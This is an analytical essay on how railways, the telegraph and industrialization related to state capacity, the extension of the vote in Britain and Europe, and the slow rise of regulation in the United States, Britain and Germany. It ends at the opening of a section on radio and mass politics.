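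The most direct evidence comes from an earlier version of *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2023), which used the spread of the railway and telegraph networks to study American federal offices. It found that places with cheaper transport and communication to Washington had more federal offices, with more power to make decisions and lower staff turnover. Kellogg Insight reports similar results for the telegraph alone. The 2026 version bases its causal estimates on railways, so the case for the telegraph remains less developed.

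The evidence that the telegraph contributed to larger armies is mixed. Onorato and colleagues argue that commanding millions of men would have been extremely difficult without it. But when they added the number of telegrams sent in each country, it predicted larger armies in only some versions of their analysis, while the results for railways held up.

The telegraph also sped up diplomacy. In July 1870 Bismarck received a telegram from the spa town of Ems about a meeting between the Prussian king and the French ambassador. He shortened it so that it read like an insult and gave it to the press. France declared war within a week. Slower communication might have given diplomats more time to calm the dispute, but Bismarck chose to provoke France.

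### Why the lag depends on the country

Wars and alliances explain the opportunities for major political change between 1859 and 1871 much better than railways and the telegraph do. Both technologies were in wide use in much of western and central Europe and the north-eastern United States by about 1850, early enough to have contributed, but comparing places does not suggest that railways triggered these opportunities. Sicily joined Italy without a railway, and Austria lost territory while its network was growing. Within Sweden and the United States, better-connected places did change more, but the changes were in day-to-day administration.

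The remaining test is easier to pass, because a Germany united under the crown that the Frankfurt Parliament offered and an independent Confederacy were both real alternatives. The states that emerged instead have mostly lasted, although Germany was divided for four decades after the Second World War. These years contained critical junctures, but railways and the telegraph did not trigger them.

| Place | Settlement | Years from 1850 |
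|---|---|---|
| United States | 1865, when the South gives up secession | 15 |
| Italy | 1870, when Rome joins | 20 |
| Germany | 1871, when the southern states join | 21 |
| Habsburg lands | 1945, after two world wars | 95 |

The lag for the three consolidations was therefore about twenty years. Wars determined all three dates, so this lag is a poor measure of how long politics needed to adjust to the technology. The Habsburg lands took much longer to settle because, within about twenty years, Germany and Hungary had overturned many of the borders drawn after the empire collapsed in 1918.

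Administration changed slowly even where railways clearly strengthened central government. The United States introduced merit hiring in 1883, but at first only for a small share of federal jobs. Swedish school inspectors had been travelling by train since the 1860s but did not gain a veto over teacher appointments until 1914.

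## Industrialization and the extension of the vote

Railways helped nineteenth-century governments supervise people more closely, but most of those people had no say in who governed them. In Britain, the first country to industrialize, the share of adults with the legal right to vote rose from roughly one in twenty in 1830 to almost all a century later. Over the same period, most of the population moved to towns and took up work in factories, mines and offices. Many scholars have concluded that industrialization led to this extension of the vote, but they disagree about how.

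### Five reforms in a century

Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill in Derbyshire in 1771. Steam-powered mills multiplied in Lancashire from the 1790s, and between the 1820s and the 1840s power looms put most hand-loom weavers out of work. By 1851 more than half the people of England and Wales lived in towns.

Until 1832 Parliament kept electoral rules that had hardly changed in two centuries. Manchester had no member of parliament of its own, while Dunwich, a medieval port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two. Aidt and Franck report in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* that only about 33 men could vote in Dunwich.

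| Act | Who gained the vote | Adults with the vote | People living in towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Mainly middle-class men with enough property | 7% | 44% |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns | 16% | 65% |
| 1884 | Farm workers, miners and other men in the counties | 28% | 70% |
| 1918 | Nearly all remaining men, and most women over 30 | 74% | 79% |
| 1928 | Women on the same terms as men | 97% | 80% |

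These commonly cited estimates are approximate. The voting shares count adults of both sexes, and the urban shares are for England and Wales at the nearest census.

Britain extended the vote as it industrialized, but with long delays. The Reform Act of 1832 came sixty years after Arkwright's first water-powered cotton mill and enfranchised very few mill workers. The largest increase in the electorate came in 1918, nearly seventy years after most of the population had come to live in towns.

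### Why an elite might give up power

The rich had reason to oppose extending the vote, since a poor majority could use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich extended it anyway because they feared revolution and because only the vote would make their promises of redistribution believable.

In their model, a small elite rules a poor majority. The poor are usually too disorganized to revolt, but an event such as a slump or a lost war occasionally gives them the chance. The elite can then offer them either money or the vote. Money would cost the elite less, but the poor know that the elite will stop paying once the danger has passed. The model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back.

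Suppose four fifths of the people are poor and earn 10 a year each, while the rich earn 110, so the average income is 30. People can avoid any tax above 40 per cent, and the government shares the revenue equally among everyone. At a 40 per cent tax, a poor person pays 4, receives 12 and ends up with 18. If the poor revolt, they take all income, but the fighting destroys 60 per cent of it, leaving each of them 15 a year from then on. Everyone values income next year at 10 per cent less than income now.

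The poor can revolt this year, but in future they will have the chance in only one year out of ten. If the elite pays them only in years when they can revolt, its offer is worth as much to a poor person as a steady income of 11.5. Revolt is worth 15, so the poor reject the offer. The vote is worth 18 because a poor majority will set the full tax every year, so only extending the vote will prevent a revolution. But if the chance to revolt returns in three years out of four, payments in those years are worth 16.2, which is more than revolt is worth, so the elite can keep power.

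The model therefore implies that a permanently strong labour movement makes extending the vote less likely, because the elite has to keep its promises anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state while Britain extended the vote. The argument depends on excluded people being able to cause serious disruption, and they might lose that ability if AI made their labour dispensable.

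The model's prediction is less clear between these extremes. If the chance to revolt returns in one year out of three, payments alone are worth only 13.2, but the poor might accept them and wait if they expected to get the vote next time. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) amended the original result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) commented further.

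If the theory is right, unrest should precede reform, and redistribution should follow it. Unrest did precede the first three British reform acts. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. But the First World War accounts for part of the rise in taxes, and redistribution does not reliably follow democracy elsewhere. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by a group including Acemoglu, Naidu and Robinson, later found no uniform fall in inequality after countries became democratic.

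Acemoglu and Robinson also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister whose government passed the 1832 act, as saying that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret him. A politician trying to persuade nervous landowners had good reason to stress the danger in any case, so the remark is weak evidence of Grey's motives.

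### Sewers, parties and soldiers

In 2004 Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico suggested that part of the elite stood to gain from a wider vote even without any threat. Growing towns needed clean water and sewers, but when few people could vote, politicians could win elections more easily by handing out jobs and contracts than by providing these services.

Suppose a government has 100 to spend and 100 voters. It can build a sewer worth 1.5 to each person, or hand out favours worth almost 2 each to 51 voters. Promising the favours wins the election, although they are worth only 1 per voter on average. With 400 voters, the government must spread the same favours over 201 people, who get about 0.5 each, so promising the sewer wins instead. The original voters are better off for having extended the vote.

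This theory predicts reform where towns are growing quickly, with or without riots, and more spending on public health afterwards. The British record fits it loosely. Parliament reformed town government in 1835, but most towns put off heavy spending on water and sewers until the last third of the century.

Other historians credit competition between parties, arguing that a party will extend the vote when it expects the new voters to support it. In 1866 the Liberal government proposed a modest extension, but Conservatives led by Benjamin Disraeli joined right-wing Liberals to defeat it, and the government fell. The Conservatives then took office without a majority, and in 1867 Disraeli carried a more radical bill than the one he had opposed. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

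Disraeli may have hoped for gratitude, but his party lost the election of 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson add that the act increased the number of voters by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest. They think both parties had come to see reform as unavoidable, especially after the Hyde Park riots of July 1866, and that each wanted to write the bill itself. On this reading, which seems right, unrest made it risky to do nothing, while party rivalry determined who got the vote and how Parliament divided the seats.

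Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni link the extension of the vote to conscription. In Novikov's summary of their argument (*State Coercion and Civil Unrest*, 2023), people in a mass army need something to fight for, which creates a demand for the vote. The theory predicts that governments will extend the franchise during or soon after large wars, and to men first. It fits the 1918 act well, since Britain had begun conscription in 1916 and many of its soldiers could not have voted under the old rules. But it cannot explain the three earlier acts, passed when Britain relied on volunteers, and it does not directly explain why women gained the vote.

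### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence linking a machine to a franchise law comes from farms rather than factories. In winter, farm workers used to thresh grain by hand to separate it from its husks, and this work could provide up to half of their income for the season. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain as by hand.

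In August 1830 farm workers in Kent began to riot. Over the next two years more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking spread across 45 counties. People called them the Swing riots after "Captain Swing", the imaginary leader whose name appeared on threatening letters.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for mentions of threshing machines and compared the machines' locations with those of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 14 per cent of those without. After adjusting for differences such as population density and distance from the first riot, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots in a parish.

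Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, so Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer Swing riots, but they had been no calmer before 1830. With this method, each machine appears to have caused 6.4 to 6.6 riots, more than sixteen times the simpler estimate.

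That estimate is probably too high for a single machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but published advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of these. If the advertisements recorded about one machine in nine, the effect of each real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. Soil could also have affected unrest in other ways, because wheat farms may have employed labourers on different terms. Caprettini and Voth partly answer this worry by showing that clay was unrelated to the share of people who worked in farming. The evidence that machines caused riots is strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

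Factories seem to have reduced the unrest. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the other half, probably because farm workers could look for jobs in town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land where labourers had grazed animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both comparisons as suggestive because they could not apply the soil method to either.

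### From the riots to the Reform Act

The Tories, who opposed reform, had governed for most of the previous quarter-century. In November 1830 they lost office, and Grey formed a government of Whigs, who supported limited reform. On 22 March 1831 his reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. That majority was too small to get the bill through Parliament intact, so Grey asked the king to call an election.

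The election of April to June 1831 was in effect a referendum on the bill. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They tested whether places with more riots elected more supporters of reform, allowing for how each place had voted in 1830. The typical constituency was a small market town surrounded by farms, and its voters would have seen or heard of the riots.

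Their simplest estimates suggest that the riots explain about half of the increase in the share of pro-reform members between 1830 and 1831. They also used travel time from Sevenoaks, in Kent, as an instrumental variable to predict how many riots each constituency would experience, since the riots had spread along the roads from that area. This method and one that matched similar constituencies gave estimates two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase.

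Sevenoaks is near London, and places close to London may have turned towards reform for other reasons, such as easier access to London newspapers. But the riots do not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of the riots, so a long-standing difference between these places is less likely.

The election gave Grey a solid majority in the Commons, but the House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn. In May 1832 Grey resigned, and unrest broke out in the industrial towns of the Midlands and the North. The king promised to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary, and the Tory lords gave way. The bill became law on 7 June.

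### Weak links between the machines and the law

Caprettini and Voth estimate how far threshing machines caused riots, while Aidt and Franck estimate how riots, whatever their cause, affected votes. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots, so the two studies do not show that the machines produced the Reform Act. Nobody has shown how many seats changed hands because of the machines.

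The riots also cannot explain why there was a bill to vote on. The Whig leaders had favoured giving more property owners the vote long before 1830, and they came to power because the Tories could not agree on a new prime minister.

In their separate study of the vote of 22 March, Aidt and Franck find that rural riots had no effect on how members voted. Violence in towns had some effect, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Some members also supported the bill because their areas stood to gain seats. The majority was one, so any of these influences could have decided the result. The Swing riots probably helped the bill most in the election that followed, by frightening voters who had not previously supported the Whigs.

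The rioters gained very little. Courts sentenced 252 of them to death, though few of the sentences were carried out. The act gave no votes to farm labourers, who did not get the vote until 1884. This is consistent with an elite that widened its ranks to protect itself, but it fits poorly with the simple version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the people who threaten revolt receive the vote.

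### France, Germany and the early democracies

France extended the vote further than Britain, and much earlier. After a revolution in 1830, less than 1 per cent of the population could vote. In February 1848 another revolution overthrew the monarchy. The moderate republicans who took over were reluctant to give all men the vote, but workers forced them to. Most of these workers were artisans, not factory workers, and about three quarters of French people still lived in the countryside.

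In 1850 France's new assembly took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and the next year Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power. He restored broad male suffrage but controlled the elections. Competitive politics returned only after Prussia defeated him in 1870, and women did not vote until 1945.

Bismarck gave the vote to all men over 25 in northern Germany in 1867 and throughout the new German Empire in 1871. No revolt forced him to. He expected conservative peasants to outvote middle-class liberals, so his decision looks more like political calculation than fear of revolt. He also gave up less power than the wide franchise suggests, because the elected parliament could not appoint ministers.

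Prussia, by far the largest state in the empire, kept a much less equal system for its own parliament. Officials divided voters into three classes that each paid a third of the taxes and had equal weight in choosing representatives. In 1849 the richest class contained about 5 per cent of voters and the poorest more than 80 per cent, so a rich man's vote counted at least sixteen times as much as a poor man's. An attempt at reform failed in 1912, when Germany was already one of the world's great industrial powers. The system ended only in November 1918, with military defeat and revolution.

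Germany fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account poorly. They date its democratization to 1919 and argue that a strong socialist movement had won welfare instead of political power. But German men gained the national vote before that movement became strong, so its strength cannot explain when they gained it. The account better explains when Germans gained control of the government, which happened much later.

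The United States also widened the vote before it industrialized. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) reports that between 50 and 80 per cent of white men in the American colonies could vote just before independence, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in Britain. By the 1820s most northern states had given the vote to all white men.

Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to plentiful land and scarce labour. In Maryland, for example, Lord Baltimore planned to rule over tenants on large estates, but labour was so scarce that many settlers soon left to set up their own farms. Because property was fairly widely spread among white men, the wealthy had less to fear from letting them vote. Women and most black Americans still could not vote.

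Sweden's case suggests that a war could help extend the vote even in a country that stayed out of it. Swedish Conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917. In November 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and during an economic crisis at home, mass protests persuaded them to give way. Fear of revolution, rather than conscription for a war, can explain why they conceded.

### Rulers who kept industry out

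A ruler may try to block industrialization if he expects it to increase pressure for reform. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. Like the Ottoman sultans with the printing press, the ruler has to weigh extra tax revenue against a weaker hold on power. He cannot count on new rulers to compensate him if he is overthrown, so he may prefer to keep the country poor.

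For example, suppose a ruler gets an income of 100 without railways and 120 with them, but only if he keeps power.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power without railways | Chance with railways | Expected income without | Expected income with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure either way | 95% | 90% | 95 | 108 | Builds |
| Secure only without change | 90% | 60% | 90 | 72 | Blocks |
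| Facing strong competition | 50% | 50% | 50 | 60 | Builds |

Rulers are most likely to block technology when they are fairly safe but would be in danger if society changed. Acemoglu and Robinson put the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary in this group. They think British landowners, and German ones after about 1850, felt secure enough to accept industry, while American politicians faced too much competition to resist it.

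Acemoglu and Robinson have good evidence that some rulers feared the political effects of new technology. Emperor Francis I of Austria rejected a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". In Russia, the finance minister of Tsar Nicholas I opposed railways because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel". Russia was certainly slow to build railways, but Acemoglu and Robinson exaggerate when they write that it built only one line during Nicholas's reign. A short line opened near St Petersburg in 1837, and the line to Moscow opened in 1851.

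Austria and Russia both changed policy after a shock. Austria began to promote industry after the revolution of 1848. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, and Tsar Alexander II then freed the serfs and built railways, because a backward country had become too easy to defeat. The model also predicts this response, since a foreign threat makes it more dangerous not to industrialize.

The theory's weakness is that nobody has independently measured how secure these rulers felt. Acemoglu and Robinson largely infer it from historians' accounts of countries whose later history they already know, and they themselves call for better measures. China and the Ottoman Empire are particularly hard to fit to the theory because many historians consider their rulers to have been firmly in control. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that these rulers were less secure than they appeared.

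Russia's rulers were right to worry that industry would bring unrest. By 1900 the country had a small but militant industrial workforce. In 1904 it went to war with Japan and raised its conscription quotas by an average of 36 per cent. In his master's thesis, Novikov finds that provinces with heavier conscription had more peasant revolts and strikes, mainly after Russia lost the war. The revolution of 1905 forced Tsar Nicholas II to accept an elected parliament. Austria gave all men an equal vote in 1907, but Hungary kept a narrow franchise until Austria-Hungary collapsed in 1918.

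### One window or several

Britain had a critical juncture between November 1830 and June 1832. Members of parliament considered keeping the old system and came within one vote of doing so in March 1831. Their choice also had lasting effects. Aidt and Leon-Ablan find in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that areas that gained representation in 1832 went on to petition Parliament more, partly because local groups had become better organized. That would have made the reform harder to reverse and further reform easier to demand.

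But industrialization did not create this opportunity for reform by itself. The Tory split, the poor harvest and the revolutions abroad all came in the same two years, after factories had been spreading for decades. Comparisons between places also give little support to the idea that industrialization extended the vote. Aidt and Franck's *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise* finds only limited support in the votes on the 1832 act for the theory that modernization produces democracy. France and the United States extended the vote to most white men while they were still largely rural, and industrial Prussia kept its unequal voting system until 1918.

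Over the whole century, industrialization is better understood as a source of growing pressure than as a trigger. It concentrated workers in towns, where they could organize, and created wealthy manufacturers who resented their exclusion. Wars and revolts largely determined when governments gave way. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution systematically led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe. In 1918 and 1919, war and the fear of revolution brought large extensions of the vote in several countries, although they had industrialized at different times.

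In Britain, broad voting rights came 88 to 98 years after industrialization. Factory industry was widespread by about 1830, nearly all men could vote from 1918, and women gained equal voting rights in 1928. The 1832 Reform Act did not settle the issue, and within a few years the Chartists, a mass movement of working people, were demanding the vote for all men. Germany's lag is harder to date. Its industry grew rapidly from the 1850s and all adults had an equal vote by 1919, which suggests a lag of about 65 years, but the Nazis ended free elections in 1933. We cannot measure a lag this way in France and the United States, because most white men there could vote before factories were common.

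## Why regulation came decades after the large corporation

In the United States, most white men could vote before any large industrial companies existed, but for decades after those companies appeared, voting did little to control them. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) cites an incomplete survey of 1832 that found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917, there were 278 firms with more than $20 million each. Congress created its first commission to regulate private business in 1887, but the commission could not set railway rates until 1906. Britain had sent inspectors into textile mills in 1833, and Germany insured workers against accidents in 1884. All three countries had factories and railways, but they differed greatly in how soon they enforced their laws on companies.

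### Laws without the power to enforce them

Railways were the first American companies to operate across many states. They often charged more for a short journey on a line without competition than for a longer journey on a competitive line, and they gave secret rebates to large customers. Several Midwestern states capped charges, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld a state's right to do this for businesses that served the public. In October 1886 the Court took much of that power away when it ruled in the Wabash case that a state could not regulate rates for journeys that crossed its borders. Less than four months later Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC).

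Later laws extended federal regulation to other kinds of business, but each left out something important.

| Law | What it required | What was missing | When that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | "Reasonable and just" railway rates | Power to set rates | 1906 |
| Sherman Act, 1890 | No monopolizing or agreements to restrain trade | A clear hold over manufacturing monopolies | 1911, when the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil |
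| Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906 | No adulterated or falsely labelled food and drugs | Proof that a drug was safe before sale | 1938 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, 1914 | No unfair methods of competition | Power over deception that hurt only customers | 1938 |

In 1894 the ICC ordered a group of railway and steamship companies to lower their freight rates from Chicago and Cincinnati to southern cities. The companies ignored the order, and the commission sued. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the law gave the ICC no power to set future rates. In the opinion, which Justia reprints, Justice David Brewer quoted laws from Georgia, Illinois and other states that explicitly gave their own commissions this power. He reasoned that Congress would have used similar words if it had meant the same thing.

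Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting from that year's rulings, complained that they stripped the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) "of authority to do anything of an effective character", according to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*. Railways won fifteen of sixteen Supreme Court cases over the ICC's rate rulings, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. The Hepburn Act of 1906 finally let the commission set maximum rates, but only after it had held a hearing and condemned the existing ones, according to Gordon's *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*.

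The food and drug law had similar trouble. According to the encyclopedia entry *Pure Food and Drug Act*, critics at the time pointed out that the law did not list purity standards for food, which made some cases hard to prove.

During the Great Depression, President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal extended federal regulation to share trading, labour relations and much else. Its main law, the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, let industries write codes of fair competition that had legal force. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. Cuellar, Levi and Weingast (2020), in *America as a Developing Country*, find this unsurprising because Roosevelt's government had paid too little attention to procedure. According to *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks* (2007), a study of the Court's citations, the Court abruptly began to uphold state and federal regulation in March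 1937. Roosevelt had just proposed adding justices, but Owen Roberts had cast the deciding vote in the first of these cases before the proposal became public.

### When a firm can outlast a court

Before 1900 Americans took most serious disputes with companies to court. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that this system broke down because large firms could afford to subvert it by hiring better lawyers, delaying cases for years, influencing the choice of judges and paying bribes. In the battle for the Erie Railroad, Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould each acquired judges who issued orders against the other, until Gould won by paying higher bribes to more members of the New York legislature. Injured workers had no such means. Glaeser and Shleifer cite an estimate that families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and nothing in about 40 per cent of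 cases.

Their model compares the penalty needed to make a firm take precautions with the cost of escaping that penalty. Suppose a workshop can fit guards to its machines for $1,000 a year, which cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10 to 5 per cent. An accident does $30,000 of harm, so the guards prevent $1,500 of expected harm a year and are worth fitting.

If a court makes the firm pay for every accident, damages must be at least $20,000 to persuade it to install guards, because guards reduce its chance of paying by only 5 percentage points. If the firm pays only when it had no guards, which is roughly how negligence works, $10,000 is enough. If an inspector catches half of the firms without guards, a fine of $2,000 is enough.

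Now suppose escaping any penalty costs $50,000 in lawyers, delay and bribes, whatever the firm's size, while everything else grows in proportion to that size.

| Size of firm | Damages needed if it pays for every accident | Damages needed if it pays only for negligence | Fine needed with inspection | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | All three |
| 4 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 | Negligence and inspection |
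| 10 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | Inspection only |
| 50 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | Nothing |

An accident at the firm of size 10 does $300,000 of harm, so the firm would rather spend $50,000 subverting the court than pay for the harm. But it has no reason to spend $50,000 to avoid a $20,000 fine from an inspector. At size 50, inspection fails too, and the only option left is to make the firm smaller. Glaeser and Shleifer interpret the campaign to break up the trusts partly in this way.

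Inspection is also crude, because inspectors can't tell which firms need guards. If guards would make no difference to the number of accidents at more than a third of the firms in this example, forcing every firm to buy them costs more than doing nothing.

The result depends on when the firm pays. The 2001 working paper, an early version of a 2003 article, assumes that a firm spends its $50,000 before any accident happens. But then the firm of size 10 would compare $50,000 with the $10,000 cost of guards and buy the guards, even if it faced only a negligence suit, so inspection would have no advantage over negligence. The argument works if firms can wait to spend the money until someone sues them. This is realistic for delay and bribery, but less so for cultivating the politicians who chose judges, which took years.

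Glaeser and Shleifer's model explains the usefulness of regulation better than its timing. They admit that firms had grown large enough to justify regulation years, and possibly decades, before 1900. They suggest three plausible reasons for the delay, none of which comes from the model: few voters had yet suffered from the failure of the courts, the legacy of the Civil War dominated elections, and journalists could not attack big business freely until there were national magazines that did not need local firms' support.

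Regulators also needed the courts, but Glaeser and Shleifer argue that a powerful agency is much harder to defeat in court than an injured individual. The ICC's record in its first two decades suggests otherwise, although the railways beat it mainly because Congress had written a vague law, and their victories can be explained without bribery.

### Rival explanations for the delay

The political scientist Stephen Skowronek explains the delay better. He argues that the nineteenth-century United States was a state of courts and parties, in which judges settled disputes and party organizations filled government jobs. His *Building a new American state* describes reform from 1877 to 1900 as patchwork and only the period from 1900 to 1920 as real reconstruction. The ICC's defeats in the 1890s and its new powers in 1906 fit those dates well. He finds the same pattern in the army and the civil service,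 which suggests that the obstacle was the general weakness of administration rather than something peculiar to railways. His account is less helpful for the years after 1920, when the Supreme Court was still rejecting major laws, though adambrown.info's *Skowronek building a new American state* summarizes him as saying that the rebuilding ended in a constitutional stalemate over who controlled the new agencies.

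In *The Novice Administrative State*, Glock (2023) examined everyone appointed to five federal commissions between 1887 and 1935 and found that few of the early members knew much about the industries they regulated. Presidents cared more about balancing parties and regions than about expertise. Glock argues that reformers wanted commissions mainly as a substitute for juries, which gave inconsistent answers about what was "reasonable". Commissioners who heard the same kind of case for years would become predictable. If he is right, the old system suffered from uncertainty as well as corruption, and companies disliked the uncertainty too.

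Some agencies gained power through their own skill. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2020) argues that officials who built a strong reputation and a network of supporters could push Congress into policies it would not otherwise have adopted. Harvey Wiley, who ran the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, campaigned for twenty years for a food and drug law before he got one in 1906. Carpenter's theory explains this law well, but not the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, because the commission had no officials beforehand to campaign for it.

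Coppin and High argue in *The Politics of Purity* that Wiley was secretly allied with firms that stood to gain from the law. Theorists of regulatory capture suspect something similar of regulation in general. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that railway companies wanted federal regulation because they could not stop undercutting one another. In 1971 the economist George Stigler proposed that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

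The capture explanation has some support for the act of 1887. Strub, writing in a student journal, reports that railway rates had fallen by 20 per cent by 1886 and that many railway managers had accepted regulation as inevitable and hoped to shape it. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian account, counts the head of the New York Central Railroad among the early converts to regulation. The companies also had good reason to welcome the Elkins Act of 1903, which punished the rebates that powerful customers extracted from them. But between 1887 and 1906 they repeatedly defeated the commission in court, which suggests that they did not control it. Capture is therefore much more helpful in explaining why the first law was weak than why Congress later strengthened it.

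No single theory explains the timing of every regulation. *Progressive Era Reform* finds that explaining the timing of even the food and drug law requires a combination of theories, which still does not fully account for the law's effects.

### Inspectors in Britain

Parliament limited children's working hours in textile mills several times before 1833, but UK Parliament notes that even the act of 1831 contained no procedures for enforcement. The Factory Act of 1833 provided for four inspectors. They could enter any mill while it was running and make binding rules, according to the text on The Victorian Web. The Peel Web reports that the idea of appointing inspectors came from manufacturers who gave evidence to the official inquiry. Evidently, some employers preferred a rule that would bind their competitors too.

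The four factory inspectors could not revisit many mills. One inspector described boys who had worked from six on Friday morning until four on Saturday afternoon, stopping only for meals and an hour at midnight (The National Archives reproduces his report). In January 1839 Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, told the government that many mill owners were still evading the law (The Peel Web's *Inspectors of Factories* reprints his letter).

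Britain had no professional civil service ready to do this work. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, shows that the first inspectors got their posts through patronage, paid their own travel costs and often stayed with the mill owners they inspected. One of Horner's assistants appears to have pocketed fines, and another lost his job within a year for taking money.

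The inspectors built a proper administration only after the law was in place. By 1840 they had taken control of appointing the doctors who certified children's ages. Horner drafted the act of 1844, which set out their rules and duties more fully. By the mid-1850s they were choosing their deputies on merit. Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, judges that Horner and his colleagues made the experiment succeed and laid the foundation for later acts covering all the major manufacturing industries.

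### Accident insurance in Germany

Germany largely took workplace accident claims out of the courts. Under a law of 1871, an injured factory worker could claim damages only by proving that the employer or a manager was at fault, which was usually difficult. In 1884 Bismarck's government made accident insurance compulsory in factories and mines. Employers in each industry paid into a common fund, which compensated injured workers regardless of who was to blame. Those who could never work again received two thirds of their wages. Because the employers' associations paid for accidents, they had a reason to issue safety rules and check that members followed them. Bismarck's motive was political, since he wanted to draw workers away from the socialists. He could rely on trained officials and existing industrial associations, and the scheme was running by October 1885.

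American states began to adopt similar workers' compensation schemes about twenty-five years later. New York's highest court struck down the state's compulsory scheme on 24 March 1911. The next day, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York City killed 146 workers. The state had to amend its constitution before it could pass a replacement that was safe from the same legal challenge.

These comparisons suggest that existing institutions affected enforcement more than technology did, but the quality of officials was only part of the difference. Britain's first inspectors were as inexperienced as the first ICC commissioners, but the inspectors kept their powers while they learned because no British court could overrule an act of Parliament. The ICC lost most of its powers within ten years. Three countries are too few to be sure, especially as their laws dealt with different problems.

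### Fifty years of small steps

The Wabash ruling of 1886 left nobody in charge of interstate railroad rates, and Congress had to choose quickly between two real alternatives. The House of Representatives had a bill that banned specific abuses and left enforcement to the courts, while the Senate preferred a commission. Congress chose the commission and later copied the form for the Federal Trade Commission and several New Deal agencies. The years 1886 and 1887 were therefore a critical juncture for the form of American regulation, although a short one that followed more than a decade of failed bills.

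Federal power over business grew much more gradually, through separate laws and rulings over fifty years. The largest advance came in the 1930s, and the Depression explains its timing better than company size does, since companies had already been large for two generations. As with industrialization and the vote, the technology created lasting pressure, and other events determined when politicians responded.

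The table gives approximate dates for wide use. The date for the United States is 1870, just after the first railway line reached the Pacific. For Britain it is 1800, when steam-powered mills were spreading in Lancashire, and for Germany it is 1855.

| Case | Law passed | Law enforced | Years from wide use to law | Years from wide use to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American railway rates | 1887 | 1906 | 17 | 36 |
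| British textile mills | 1833 | 1844 | 33 | 44 |
| German industrial accidents | 1884 | 1885 | 29 | 30 |

The United States passed its first law soonest after the technology spread, but then took nineteen years to make it work, compared with eleven in Britain and one in Germany. Businesses kept challenging the federal government's basic power to regulate them until the Supreme Court accepted that power in 1937. If 1937 counts as the settlement, the American lag was about 67 years.

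## Radio and mass politics

Congress set up a commission for radio forty years after it set up one for the railways. By then, broadcasting had begun to change who could hear a politician. Newspapers reached only people who could read and who lived where papers were delivered. A politician on the radio could reach millions of people at once, including remote farmers and people who could not read. *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999) cites a survey on the 1940 US presidential campaign in which 52 per cent of voters named radio as their main source of information and 38 per cent named newspapers.

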